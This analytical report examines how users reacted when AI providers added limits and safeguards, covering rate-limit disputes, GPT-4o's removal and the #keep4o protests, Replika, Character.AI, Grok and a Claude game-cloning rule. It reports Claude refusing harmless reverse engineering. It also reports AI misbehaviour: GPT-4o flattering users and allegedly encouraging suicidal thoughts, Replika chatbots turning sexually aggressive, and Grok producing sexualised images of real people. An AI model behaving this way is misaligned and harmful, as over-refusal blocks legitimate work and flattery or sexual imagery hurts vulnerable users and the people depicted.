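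Some users asked OpenAI to lift the restored five-hour limit at weekends or make it optional, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Codex恢复5小时限额，用户哀嚎* (2026). They had lived with the limit until July, and OpenAI had called its removal temporary, but six weeks without it was apparently enough for some of them to treat the looser terms as normal. Nobody measured how many felt this way. OpenAI kept the limit, and *How resets work in Codex* still lists it for Plus. The same page describes the free resets that OpenAI sometimes gives out as discretionary.

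In early November OpenAI announced that ChatGPT and Codex would share one allowance. It said most subscribers would not have to wait for resets more often, according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. Later that month it emailed users that it had been undercounting some requests to its GPT-6.2 models. Gupta (2026) complained in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email gave no figures. On 1 December, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported that Sottiaux had called the old calculation a "billing mistake" and that users could now reach their limit up to 40% faster. At that rate, an allowance that used to last five hours would last about three and a half. OpenAI has not reversed the correction, but it is too early to say that the change has held.

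| Change | Before | After | Notice | Share affected | What users did | Provider within a month | Provider within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Free Team, 2023 | Free team features | From $300 a year | 1 month | Under 2% | Protested, upgraded or sought exemptions | Cancelled the change, promised refunds | Left the plan in place |
| Unity Runtime Fee, 2023 | No fee per installation | Up to $0.20 each | 3½ months | Under 10% of customers | Protested, switched off ads | Exempted existing games, capped the fee | Cancelled the fee, announced higher subscription prices |
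| Twitter reading caps, 2023 | No announced cap | 600 posts a day if unverified | None | "Small percentage" (Twitter) | Complained | Raised caps within hours | Apparently announced no end date |
| Cursor Pro, 2025 | 500 fast responses, then slower ones | $20 of usage, unlimited Auto | None | Not published | Complained, sought refunds | Offered refunds, kept pricing | Began charging for Auto |
| Docker Hub downloads, 2020 | Unlimited | 100 or 200 per six hours | Over 2 months | Small minority (Docker) | Logged in, paid or left | Kept limits | Kept limits |
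| Twitter API, 2023 | Free reading and posting | From $100 a month to read | 1 week, then extended | Not published | Closed bots and research projects | Postponed the change | Exempted public alerts, kept prices |
| Reddit API, 2023 | Free | $0.24 per 1,000 requests | 1 month from price | Under 10% of users (Reddit) | Closed communities and apps | Exempted some tools | Kept prices |
| Claude weekly caps, 2025 | Five-hour limit | Two weekly caps added | 1 month | Under 5% | Complained | Kept both caps | Dropped the Opus cap |
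| ChatGPT Plus five-hour limit, 2026 | Weekly cap only, for six weeks | Five-hour limit restored | 1 day | Not published | Complained | Kept limit | Too early |
| GPT-6.2 usage count, 2026 | Some requests undercounted | Limits up to 40% sooner | Not clear | Not published | Complained | Too early | Too early |

### Why some companies backed down

Longer notice did not ensure that a change lasted. Unity gave the longest notice and eventually cancelled its fee, while OpenAI gave one day's notice and kept its limit. Notice helps people prepare for a change, but it also gives them time to organise against it.

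The share of users affected is also a poor guide to whether a company will back down. Docker reversed a change that affected under 2% of its users, while Anthropic kept one that may have affected a larger share. Companies often quote small percentages to reassure everyone else, but the affected Docker users maintained software that many other people downloaded.

How easily users can leave affects whether their complaints work, but it doesn't fully explain the outcome. Open-source projects could move their images from Docker Hub to GitHub. Unity developers would have struggled to rebuild a finished game, but they could choose Godot, a free engine, for their next one. Both cases fit Hirschman's idea that complaints work better when customers might leave. Claude subscribers could leave more easily than game developers, yet Anthropic kept its general cap. The $200 plans may have weakened the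 threat of leaving. Willison, in *Cursor*, expected that most professional programmers could justify only one such subscription, which ties them to the assistant they have picked.

Changing the terms of work people had already done seems to have been especially hard to defend. Unity first gave up charging for existing games, Docker first promised not to delete existing public images, and Cursor refunded charges subscribers had already run up. Reddit, however, kept its prices, which applied only to future requests but still made years of work on Apollo worthless.

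The explanation that best fits the cases is whether the company needed the protesters. Open-source maintainers supplied images that drew other customers to Docker Hub. Unity earned $355 million of its $544 million revenue that quarter from the division that includes its advertising business, and it acknowledged in its *Shareholder Letter Q3 2023* (2023) that the fee had reduced this division's revenue. The loss was probably modest, since Unity later told investors that the effect on quarterly earnings was not significant, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Unity shares fall despite revenue growth*. But Unity also needed developers to adopt its future versions. By contrast, Anthropic would have saved money if the subscriber who used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan had left.

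Reddit needed its volunteer moderators, and it exempted their tools while keeping the price for everyone else. Twitter likewise made an exception for public agencies. Companies may exempt the groups they need most, but this is hard to judge afterwards because any group that wins a concession then looks indispensable. A fair test would estimate how much a company needed each group before anyone knew the outcome.

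Ten hand-picked cases, most of them famous disputes, cannot show how often companies back down. Sorting them into "reversed" and "held" also hides how much of each change the company usually kept. Docker's Free Team users kept everything they stood to lose, but Unity customers ended up with higher subscription prices, and Cursor refunded subscribers while keeping the plan in force.

### What carries over to safety restrictions

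A rate limit usually spreads a small loss over many people, while a safeguard puts a large loss on a few, such as virologists who can no longer ask about viruses. Olson's theory suggests that these few will organise well, but the pricing cases suggest that they will still lose if the provider can do without them. A provider may find it easy to keep a restriction that affects one small profession, unless many other customers depend on that profession's work, as Docker's customers depended on open-source maintainers. Security researchers might be an exception of this kind if they use a model to find flaws in software that the provider's other customers run.

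Several of the concessions that ended these disputes are also unsuitable for safety restrictions. Unity could exempt existing games because it wanted future revenue. A provider that exempted existing users from a new safeguard would leave the danger in place, and one that sold exemptions would let anyone with enough money cause the harm. Exceptions for identifiable groups are more suitable. Twitter's exception for public agencies and Reddit's for accessibility apps resemble trusted access.

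Providers can defend a safety restriction, unlike a price rise, by pointing to harm it would prevent to other people. Users may accept a loss for that reason that they would not accept for the company's profits. But they have to believe the reason, and the history of commercial limits makes them doubtful.

Users doubted OpenAI's explanation for restoring its five-hour limit because Sottiaux had recently said the company was not short of computing power, according to 凤凰网. The same report suggests another motive, which is that people were buying cheap disposable accounts that had become far more valuable without the limit. Reddit complained that AI companies were taking its data for free, but its prices also shut down apps that competed with its own. A company can have more than one reason for a change, and outsiders usually can't tell which mattered more.

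Users may also fail to distinguish safety changes from commercial ones. In September 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude to adults. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a blog post that collects complaints, treated this restriction and OpenAI's usage limits as parts of the same worsening deal for customers. One commenter it quotes said they would cancel and use an open model if Anthropic asked for identification. The blog looks for complaints, so it can't show how common that view was.

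Users can more easily suspect a financial motive when a safety measure also benefits the company. An identity check gives it personal data, and a block that disappears on a more expensive plan looks like a way to sell upgrades. Some users had similar doubts about Fable 5, whose launch combined new safeguards with a plan to take the model out of subscriptions. If people think the real reason is money, they have grounds to treat the restriction as negotiable, since Docker and Unity both backed down. The provider might then face a longer protest than the safeguard's actual burden on users would justify.

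## GPT-4o: studies of users who resisted its removal

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first removal, in August 2025, lasted a few days, but the second, in February 2026, remains in effect. Both involved the same model and the same protest hashtag, so they are easier to compare than price rises and rate limits at different companies. Three studies examined what users wrote in protest, and a fourth tested whether newer models had lost the empathy that users said they missed.

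### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, which Wu calculates is the longest run of any model after the original one. Many users had more than a year to learn how it behaved, and people who joined during that time may never have used anything else.

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users had done well in testing. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. A model's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is good for its users, and so are the later protests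 against GPT-4o's removal.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users without notice. In the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Futurism reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, reversed the decision within roughly a day, while Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates his promise to bring the model back to the following Sunday. Altman wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on in their work, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). He also promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026). But only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* noted that this left many vulnerable users without it unless they paid $20 a month.

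On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered a choice of tones and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Fortune (2026) reported that supporters begged Altman to keep the model, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April, but only inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

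The API access OpenAI had promised did not cover every version of GPT-4o. Four days after the retirement, the company removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API model that provided ChatGPT's updated version of GPT-4o. According to Wu, the newest fixed version still available to developers as of August 2026 dated from November 2024. Users with the technical skill to switch to the API could therefore use only a slightly different version of GPT-4o from the one they had used in ChatGPT.

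### Safety concerns and the routing dispute

OpenAI gave product reasons for retiring GPT-4o, but it also had safety reasons. Three days before the first removal, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the model had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over suicides and three over delusions and other psychological harm.

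On the day of the first lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In it, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations and reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. By then OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for its subscribers, so it was offering them a model that it considered worse for people in distress.

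In October, OpenAI published more detailed figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Clinicians found that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations where users showed emotional reliance, and 52% fewer where they discussed suicide or self-harm, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

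These gains don't all apply to the version of GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August. On OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance, the October version behaved as intended 97% of the time and its predecessor only 50%. So the safety case for moving people off GPT-4o was probably weaker at the first removal than at the second.

Between the two removals, OpenAI added a safeguard to GPT-4o. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through its answer. OpenAI had found that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

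Later that month, subscribers noticed that GPT-4o's answers had changed. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the company had started testing the routing. He said it worked message by message and covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. The Decoder reported that the app didn't notify users of a switch, so they would learn of it only by asking the model.

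Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the routing off, and that many who paid for a choice of models were furious. One called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Another user, in the OpenAI forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, claimed that OpenAI was diverting harmless messages to save computing resources. Users can show that ChatGPT rerouted a harmless message, but the cause could just as easily be a false positive as an attempt to save computing resources.

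OpenAI kept the routing, even though it had more of the features that provoke reactance than the February retirement did. It was a safety restriction on a model people already used, users could not opt out, and OpenAI described only vaguely when it applied. The company's October post listed the routing among its safeguards.

### What the protesters wrote

Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts. About 13% of posts described depending on GPT-4o for work and 27% described attachment to it, with 6% counted in both figures. Almost 59% fitted none of the study's ten categories, so many posts evidently did not describe in detail what the user had lost.

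Some users thought of GPT-4o as a particular individual. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai suggests that this is why few posts discussed moving to another service, although some users of other companion apps had recreated their companions elsewhere. A business can rewrite its prompts for a competitor's model, but these users thought their companion could exist only on GPT-4o. That left them able to protest but not to switch, which in Hirschman's terms is voice without exit.

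Lai also tested whether posts about losing a choice were more likely to demand rights, such as consent or a say in OpenAI's decisions, using a program that searched each post for lists of phrases. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others, a ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval: 1.28 to 2.68). Language about grief and attachment did not differ significantly between the two groups. The association was strongest in the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% of which also used rights language. In the 41 posts that described the loss of choice less harshly, the share was 14.6%, no higher than in posts that barely mentioned it.

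The abstract calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst" of the protest, but the study can't establish that. People who already thought OpenAI had violated their rights may have been more inclined to write "forced". The accounts also averaged almost four posts each, and the calculation treats every post as independent, so the interval is probably too narrow. Still, the pattern is what reactance theory predicts. If the theory is right, letting people keep an old model would reduce complaints about rights while that option lasted. Safety restrictions rarely leave that option, so the complaints would probably continue.

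Wu's sample is much larger and covers both removals. It contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, classified the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret. About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and 48% made a specific demand. The table ranks the categories in each column separately. A post could have only one theme but several reasons or demands.

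| Main theme (% of interpretable posts) | Reason (% of posts giving one) | Demand (% of posts making one) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and trust in it, 15.3 | Trust and continuity of a relationship, 36.7 | Accountability from OpenAI, 46.3 |
| Experiences with GPT-4o, 14.9 | Style and quality of its answers, 30.6 | Restored or continued access, 42.1 |
| Organising the protest, 10.9 | Users' rights, 29.2 | An end to interventions in its behaviour, 20.8 |
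| User rights and AI governance, 9.7 | No equivalent alternative, 28.2 | More control for users, 19.8 |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive, 9.5 | Public value and ethics, 25.2 | An end to stigma, 12.9 |
| Interventions in its behaviour, 7.9 | Personal support and shared history, 11.4 | Rights and welfare of users or AI, 12.2 |
| Handling of the transition, 6.7 | Other, 1.6 | A fair transition, 11.6 |
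| Alternatives to GPT-4o, 2.3 | | Long-term preservation, 3.5 |
| No clear theme, 22.8 | | Other, 1.4; compensation, 1.1 |

Getting the model back was the second most common demand. Almost 16,000 posts made other demands without asking for access, most often that OpenAI explain its decisions and take responsibility for them. A provider that restored a model would therefore satisfy only part of the movement.

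About 10% of all interpretable posts demanded an end to interventions in GPT-4o's behaviour. This demand is the closest measure of opposition to safety restrictions, because the interventions include routing and safety mechanisms. Wu found that 39% of these posts also complained that no alternative was equivalent. For these users, a safeguard that switched models amounted to removing GPT-4o for part of a conversation.

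Protest posts peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI did not reverse. There were fewer posts when the company did give in, so their number evidently didn't decide the outcome.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Wu had checked the classification of reasons, but not yet that of themes and demands. The check used 200 posts, five AI models and one human. Agreement on the main reasons ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

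Both hashtag samples also overstate opposition, and a few committed users can account for many of the posts. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each. Some people who missed GPT-4o may have kept quiet out of embarrassment, since many posts objected to portrayals of its users as addicted or delusional. But nothing suggests that silent supporters outnumbered the people who moved to the new model.

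*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English posts in a much smaller sample of 150, almost all of them from X, written on 8 and 9 August. Naito classified 78% of the 74 Japanese posts as expressing emotional attachment, compared with 38% of the 76 English ones. The odds that a post expressed attachment were 5.9 times as high in Japanese (confidence interval 2.9 to 12.1). A provider that looked only at English-speaking users could therefore badly misjudge the likely reaction, although the gap may partly reflect who posts on X in each country.

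Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which a provider or regulator can still change a model's behaviour, which is close to the claim this report examines. The study shows that many people who posted in the first two days after GPT-4o's removal were attached to it. Although the paper's subtitle mentions regulatory acceptance, Naito counted expressions of attachment and did not ask anyone whether they would accept a regulation or a safety update. The effect on providers and regulators is therefore a plausible inference from the study.

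### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Protesters often called the newer models cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this with 14 conversations about mental health or companionship, scripted by a clinical psychologist. They ran each script five times on each of three OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Difference between models |
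|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | Not significant (p = 0.115) |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Significant (p = 0.001) |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Significant (p < 0.001) |

The newer models showed no loss of empathy. They were better at detecting danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. But in a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini only 7.64. Moving users to the newer model would have reduced the risk of missing a crisis but increased the risk of unsafe advice.

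The empathy result is weaker than the paper's title implies. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference. The first author's company makes the automated judge, and nobody had yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. Keeman and Keeman also tested GPT-5-mini through the API, whereas most ChatGPT users had moved to GPT-5.2 by the time GPT-4o was retired.

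A script of ten messages also can't reproduce months of shared history, and the most common reason users gave in the posts Wu studied was trust and the continuity of a relationship. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was more erratic, so people remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and that model had no comparable following. They reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true but makes their explanation hard to test.

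The protesters may instead have found GPT-5 cold because OpenAI trained it to steer attached users towards other people. Someone who wanted a companion could react that way even if each reply was sympathetic. If so, the protesters had noticed a real change, which OpenAI counted as an improvement and their preferred measure of empathy would not detect.

### Why the second removal held

OpenAI gave no notice in 2025 and about two weeks' notice in 2026. The 2026 notice addressed one of the complaints from August 2025, but it was short compared with the six months OpenAI gave for several API models, and the number of protest posts rose quickly after the announcement. GPT-4o's earlier return as a legacy model may have mattered more as an informal warning, since it gave anyone who followed the news about six months to prepare for losing the model again.

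By February OpenAI also had a better replacement in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it had built partly in response to complaints about GPT-5's tone. Users could now adjust the models' warmth. These changes did not satisfy everyone. Of the posts in Wu's sample that gave a reason, 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Wu doesn't break that figure down by month, so it is unclear whether the complaint became less common as the models improved.

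The fall in use probably made the biggest difference. In August OpenAI took GPT-4o away from people who had been using it as their default the day before. By February almost everyone had spent six months with a newer default, which had presumably become their reference point. The remaining users were also easier for OpenAI to do without, the same factor that best explained the outcomes of the pricing disputes.

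However, OpenAI had helped reduce use by restricting GPT-4o to subscribers. OpenAI does not specify whether the 0.1% refers to all users or only to those who could select the model. If it refers to all users, and one in twenty of them paid, 0.1% of the total would equal 2% of subscribers. For every 100 million daily users, it would be 100,000 people, compared with the 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample.

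OpenAI's legal exposure had also grown. The company restored GPT-4o before the Raine lawsuit was filed, and by November it faced at least eight lawsuits over harm to users. In the two-period model, this kind of liability makes a provider more willing to tighten restrictions. But retiring a model can't undo past harm, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o for more than five months after the first suit. It may have relied on routing to limit the risk in the meantime. Only internal documents could show how much the lawsuits influenced the decision to retire the model.

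All four conditions changed between August and February, so comparing the two removals can't show how much each one mattered. Fewer users and a better replacement are the most likely explanations for the different outcomes, because they reduced what OpenAI stood to lose and the company cited both as its reasons. Two weeks' notice probably would not have made the first removal succeed, since GPT-4o was still the model most people used.

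Both removals were partly product decisions, since OpenAI wanted to concentrate on newer models. It had never presented the first removal as a safeguard, so it could restore GPT-4o without openly abandoning one. Routing is better evidence about safety restrictions, and OpenAI kept it despite the anger. But routing affected only some messages, and users who didn't notice a switch had no reason to protest. OpenAI's success in keeping it therefore does not show that the company could have withdrawn GPT-4o on safety grounds in August.

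Restoring GPT-4o made it easier to retire later, because most people gradually stopped using it in the meantime. Those who stayed included the users most attached to it, and they spent another six months with a model OpenAI had found was worse at handling emotional reliance. In the January announcement, OpenAI also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", so the complaints may have led it to loosen other restrictions even as it refused to bring GPT-4o back.

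## Safeguards added to AI products already in use

OpenAI had several reasons for retiring GPT-4o, so that case is hard to interpret. The motives are clearer for Replika, Character.AI and Grok. Each product allowed something that was hurting people or seemed likely to, and the company then removed it for existing users when regulators were already asking questions.

### Replika's erotic roleplay

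Replika, an app available since 2016, lets people create a chatbot companion. In March 2023 it had 2 million users, 250,000 of them paying, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). For $69.99 a year, a subscriber could make the chatbot a romantic partner, and many used it for erotic roleplay. The company's former head of AI told Tong that the company had put more emphasis on sexual content once it realised that this sold subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, disputed this and said the company had never promised adult content.

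Replika's maker had considered limiting romance before. According to The Decoder, it dropped the idea because users persuaded it that romantic conversations helped with loneliness. A count of public reversals would not include decisions like this.

Other users had the opposite complaint. Business Insider (2023) recalls reports that a once helpful companion had become "unbearably sexually aggressive". *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed app reviews that described such behaviour. Only 23 of the reviews (2.9%) complained about the roleplay feature itself, mainly because of how it might affect children. That worry was reasonable, because although the company said it excluded minors, it had no age checks until 2 February 2023, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

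On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data. It gave the company 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. At about the same time, Replika's chatbots stopped taking part in erotic roleplay worldwide, without warning. Kuyda told Tong that the change had nothing to do with the Italian order. The timing makes that hard to believe, although an order about Italian users can't fully explain a worldwide change.

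In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues used the removal as a natural experiment. They collected 12,793 posts written by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, and used language models to classify the emotion in each.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
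| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental-health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts containing "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose sixfold, but much of that increase came from people posting four times as often. The share of posts that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%. De Freitas and colleagues found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused the increase.

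The evidence on mental health is weaker. When two of the researchers read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, they found that 34 explicitly described a struggle and 32 blamed changes to Replika. Those 32 people may have been in distress, and forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide hotlines. But the study can't show how common this was among 2 million users, most of whom never posted. Refund requests are also an unreliable measure of how many subscribers left.

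People who did post were unusually attached. In a survey of 101 Replika users from the same forums, De Freitas and colleagues found that they felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. Another 120 users rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

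Seven weeks after the Italian order, Kuyda offered everyone who had joined before 1 February the chance to switch back to the old version. She wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give people "their partners back exactly the way they were". People who joined later would not get erotic roleplay. Less than 24 hours after making the offer, she told Tong (2023) that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched, so the final share was probably higher. Even 2% of 2 million users would be 40,000 people.

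De Freitas and colleagues tested how much it helps to offer users the old version back. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update, and told some of them that it had made their companion cold. Average mourning in that group was 50.6 without the offer and 39.0 with it, so the offer reduced distress by about a quarter, at least in an imagined case. Among people who imagined no change, the offer raised the average from 8.5 to 16.2, perhaps because it made them suspect that something had changed.

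Replika's compromise also weakened the safeguard. Anyone who had joined before February could go back to the old chatbot, and the company had never checked their ages at signup. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Replika's maker €5 million and found that its newer age checks were still deficient in several ways.

### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021, and by March 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Teenagers could hold open-ended conversations with almost any character, for as long as they liked.

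In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after long and intimate exchanges with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother sued that October. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More families sued over the following year.

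On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It first limited their chats to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over the next few weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. The company said it acted because regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also mentions the lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers.

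The ban came about three years after the app opened to the public, 21 months after Setzer's death and a year after his mother's lawsuit. Before the ban, the company had tried the milder measure of filtering what minors could talk about. The company settled the Setzer case, and the families' claims have not gone through a trial that could establish how many deaths or injuries the app caused. But many minors used the app. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 40 state attorneys general put the number of US accounts with a declared age under 18 at 2.1 million.

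Character.AI's age restriction has held for a year, and Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists it as still in force. It is less clear how well the restriction works, because a teenager can claim to be an adult. Child-safety advocates praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

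According to SiliconANGLE, about 10% of Character.ai's 20 million users were affected. Revenue kept rising. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sworn statement in which the company's new chief executive put advertising revenue at $0.5 million in July 2025 and $2.5 million in August 2026. Subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million that August. Advertising was a new business in 2025, so it might have grown faster with teenagers on the app.

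By October 2026 the company reported 12 million monthly users. If that figure is comparable with the earlier 20 million, the ban on minors explains only about 2 million of the 8 million drop. Some of the other users lost may have been teenagers who had posed as adults and were caught by age checks. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* also describes a revolt among adult users over adverts, usage limits, fewer models and "frustrating guardrails". Because these complaints were mixed together, it is impossible to tell how many people left because of safety measures.

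Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The company's finances don't suggest that its age limit ruined it. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and if the age limit had cut its revenue by a tenth, that would have been about $0.5 million. Computing made up 45% of its costs, and according to the sworn statement, lawsuits and regulators had deterred investors. Many of those lawsuits were about what had happened while the app was open to teenagers. A company that launches permissively can face the legal costs of the harm years later, when many claims arrive together.

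Adult users may now lose the app as well. Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), but the deal would not keep the service running. A court approved rules for an auction on 4 November (company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The service will close unless somebody bids to continue it.

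### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave users of X a button for editing any picture on the site with its chatbot, Grok. Many people used Grok to undress women in photographs, and some did the same to children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026). The group did not examine the prompts, so some of those images may show people who don't exist.

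xAI's first response, on 9 January 2026, was to let only paying subscribers make images by replying to posts on X. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. It also left free ways to do the same thing elsewhere in the product. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. Later that day, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

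The whole process took about three weeks, far less than at Replika or Character.AI. But the Center's estimated rate works out to more than 270,000 sexualised images a day from Grok, so each day of delay between the paywall and the wider restriction may have done more harm than a month of delay at a smaller service.

The restriction stayed in place but did not work reliably. Reuters reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) that its reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts just after the announcement, and for 29 of 43 in a second round of tests later in January. Meanwhile, Grok's public account on X had stopped producing them in such numbers. xAI had evidently fixed the public account, where everyone could see the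 problem, before the chatbot people used in private.

The change's effect on xAI's revenue is unclear. There was no campaign like #keep4o, perhaps because few people would argue under their own names for keeping a tool that undresses strangers in images.

### Games, regions and middlemen

In October 2026, users noticed that Anthropic had restricted copying video games. No government is known to have ordered the restriction. Hobbyists had been using AI agents to work out a game's source code from the finished program, a job that once took teams of volunteers years. On 15 October, decomp.dev, a site for people who did this by hand, announced that it would close because AI had broken the community around the work, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

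Other people were copying games for money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that some developers received threats that a scammer would turn their public demo into a complete game and release it first. A user then published what appeared to be a new instruction to Claude that allowed original games and games in an existing genre, but not recreations of a specific game. Users also found that Claude refused some harmless reverse engineering, and many game developers complained that it would not work on their own projects.

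These accounts come from users, and Tom's Hardware treats the link between the scams and the rule as likely but not established. If the instruction is genuine, it is a restriction that a provider can add in an afternoon. But because it is only a sentence in plain English, it can't verify whether the person asking owns the game.

The rule also doesn't fit Olson's pattern, in which the people a safeguard protects are too scattered to defend it. This rule protects game studios, which know what they stand to lose and may be paying for Claude themselves. But it also blocks some independent developers. Anthropic could probably make the rule more precise by letting studios prove ownership, much as it verifies security teams. The rule is only a few weeks old, so it is too early to say whether it will last.

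EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that in November both companies changed who could use their models. Anthropic announced on 8 October that from 12 November it would bar use of Claude in regions it does not support, and by any organisation with its headquarters or majority owners there. Anthropic called this a clarification. It had announced a similar ownership rule in September 2025, so some of the affected companies had more than a year's warning.

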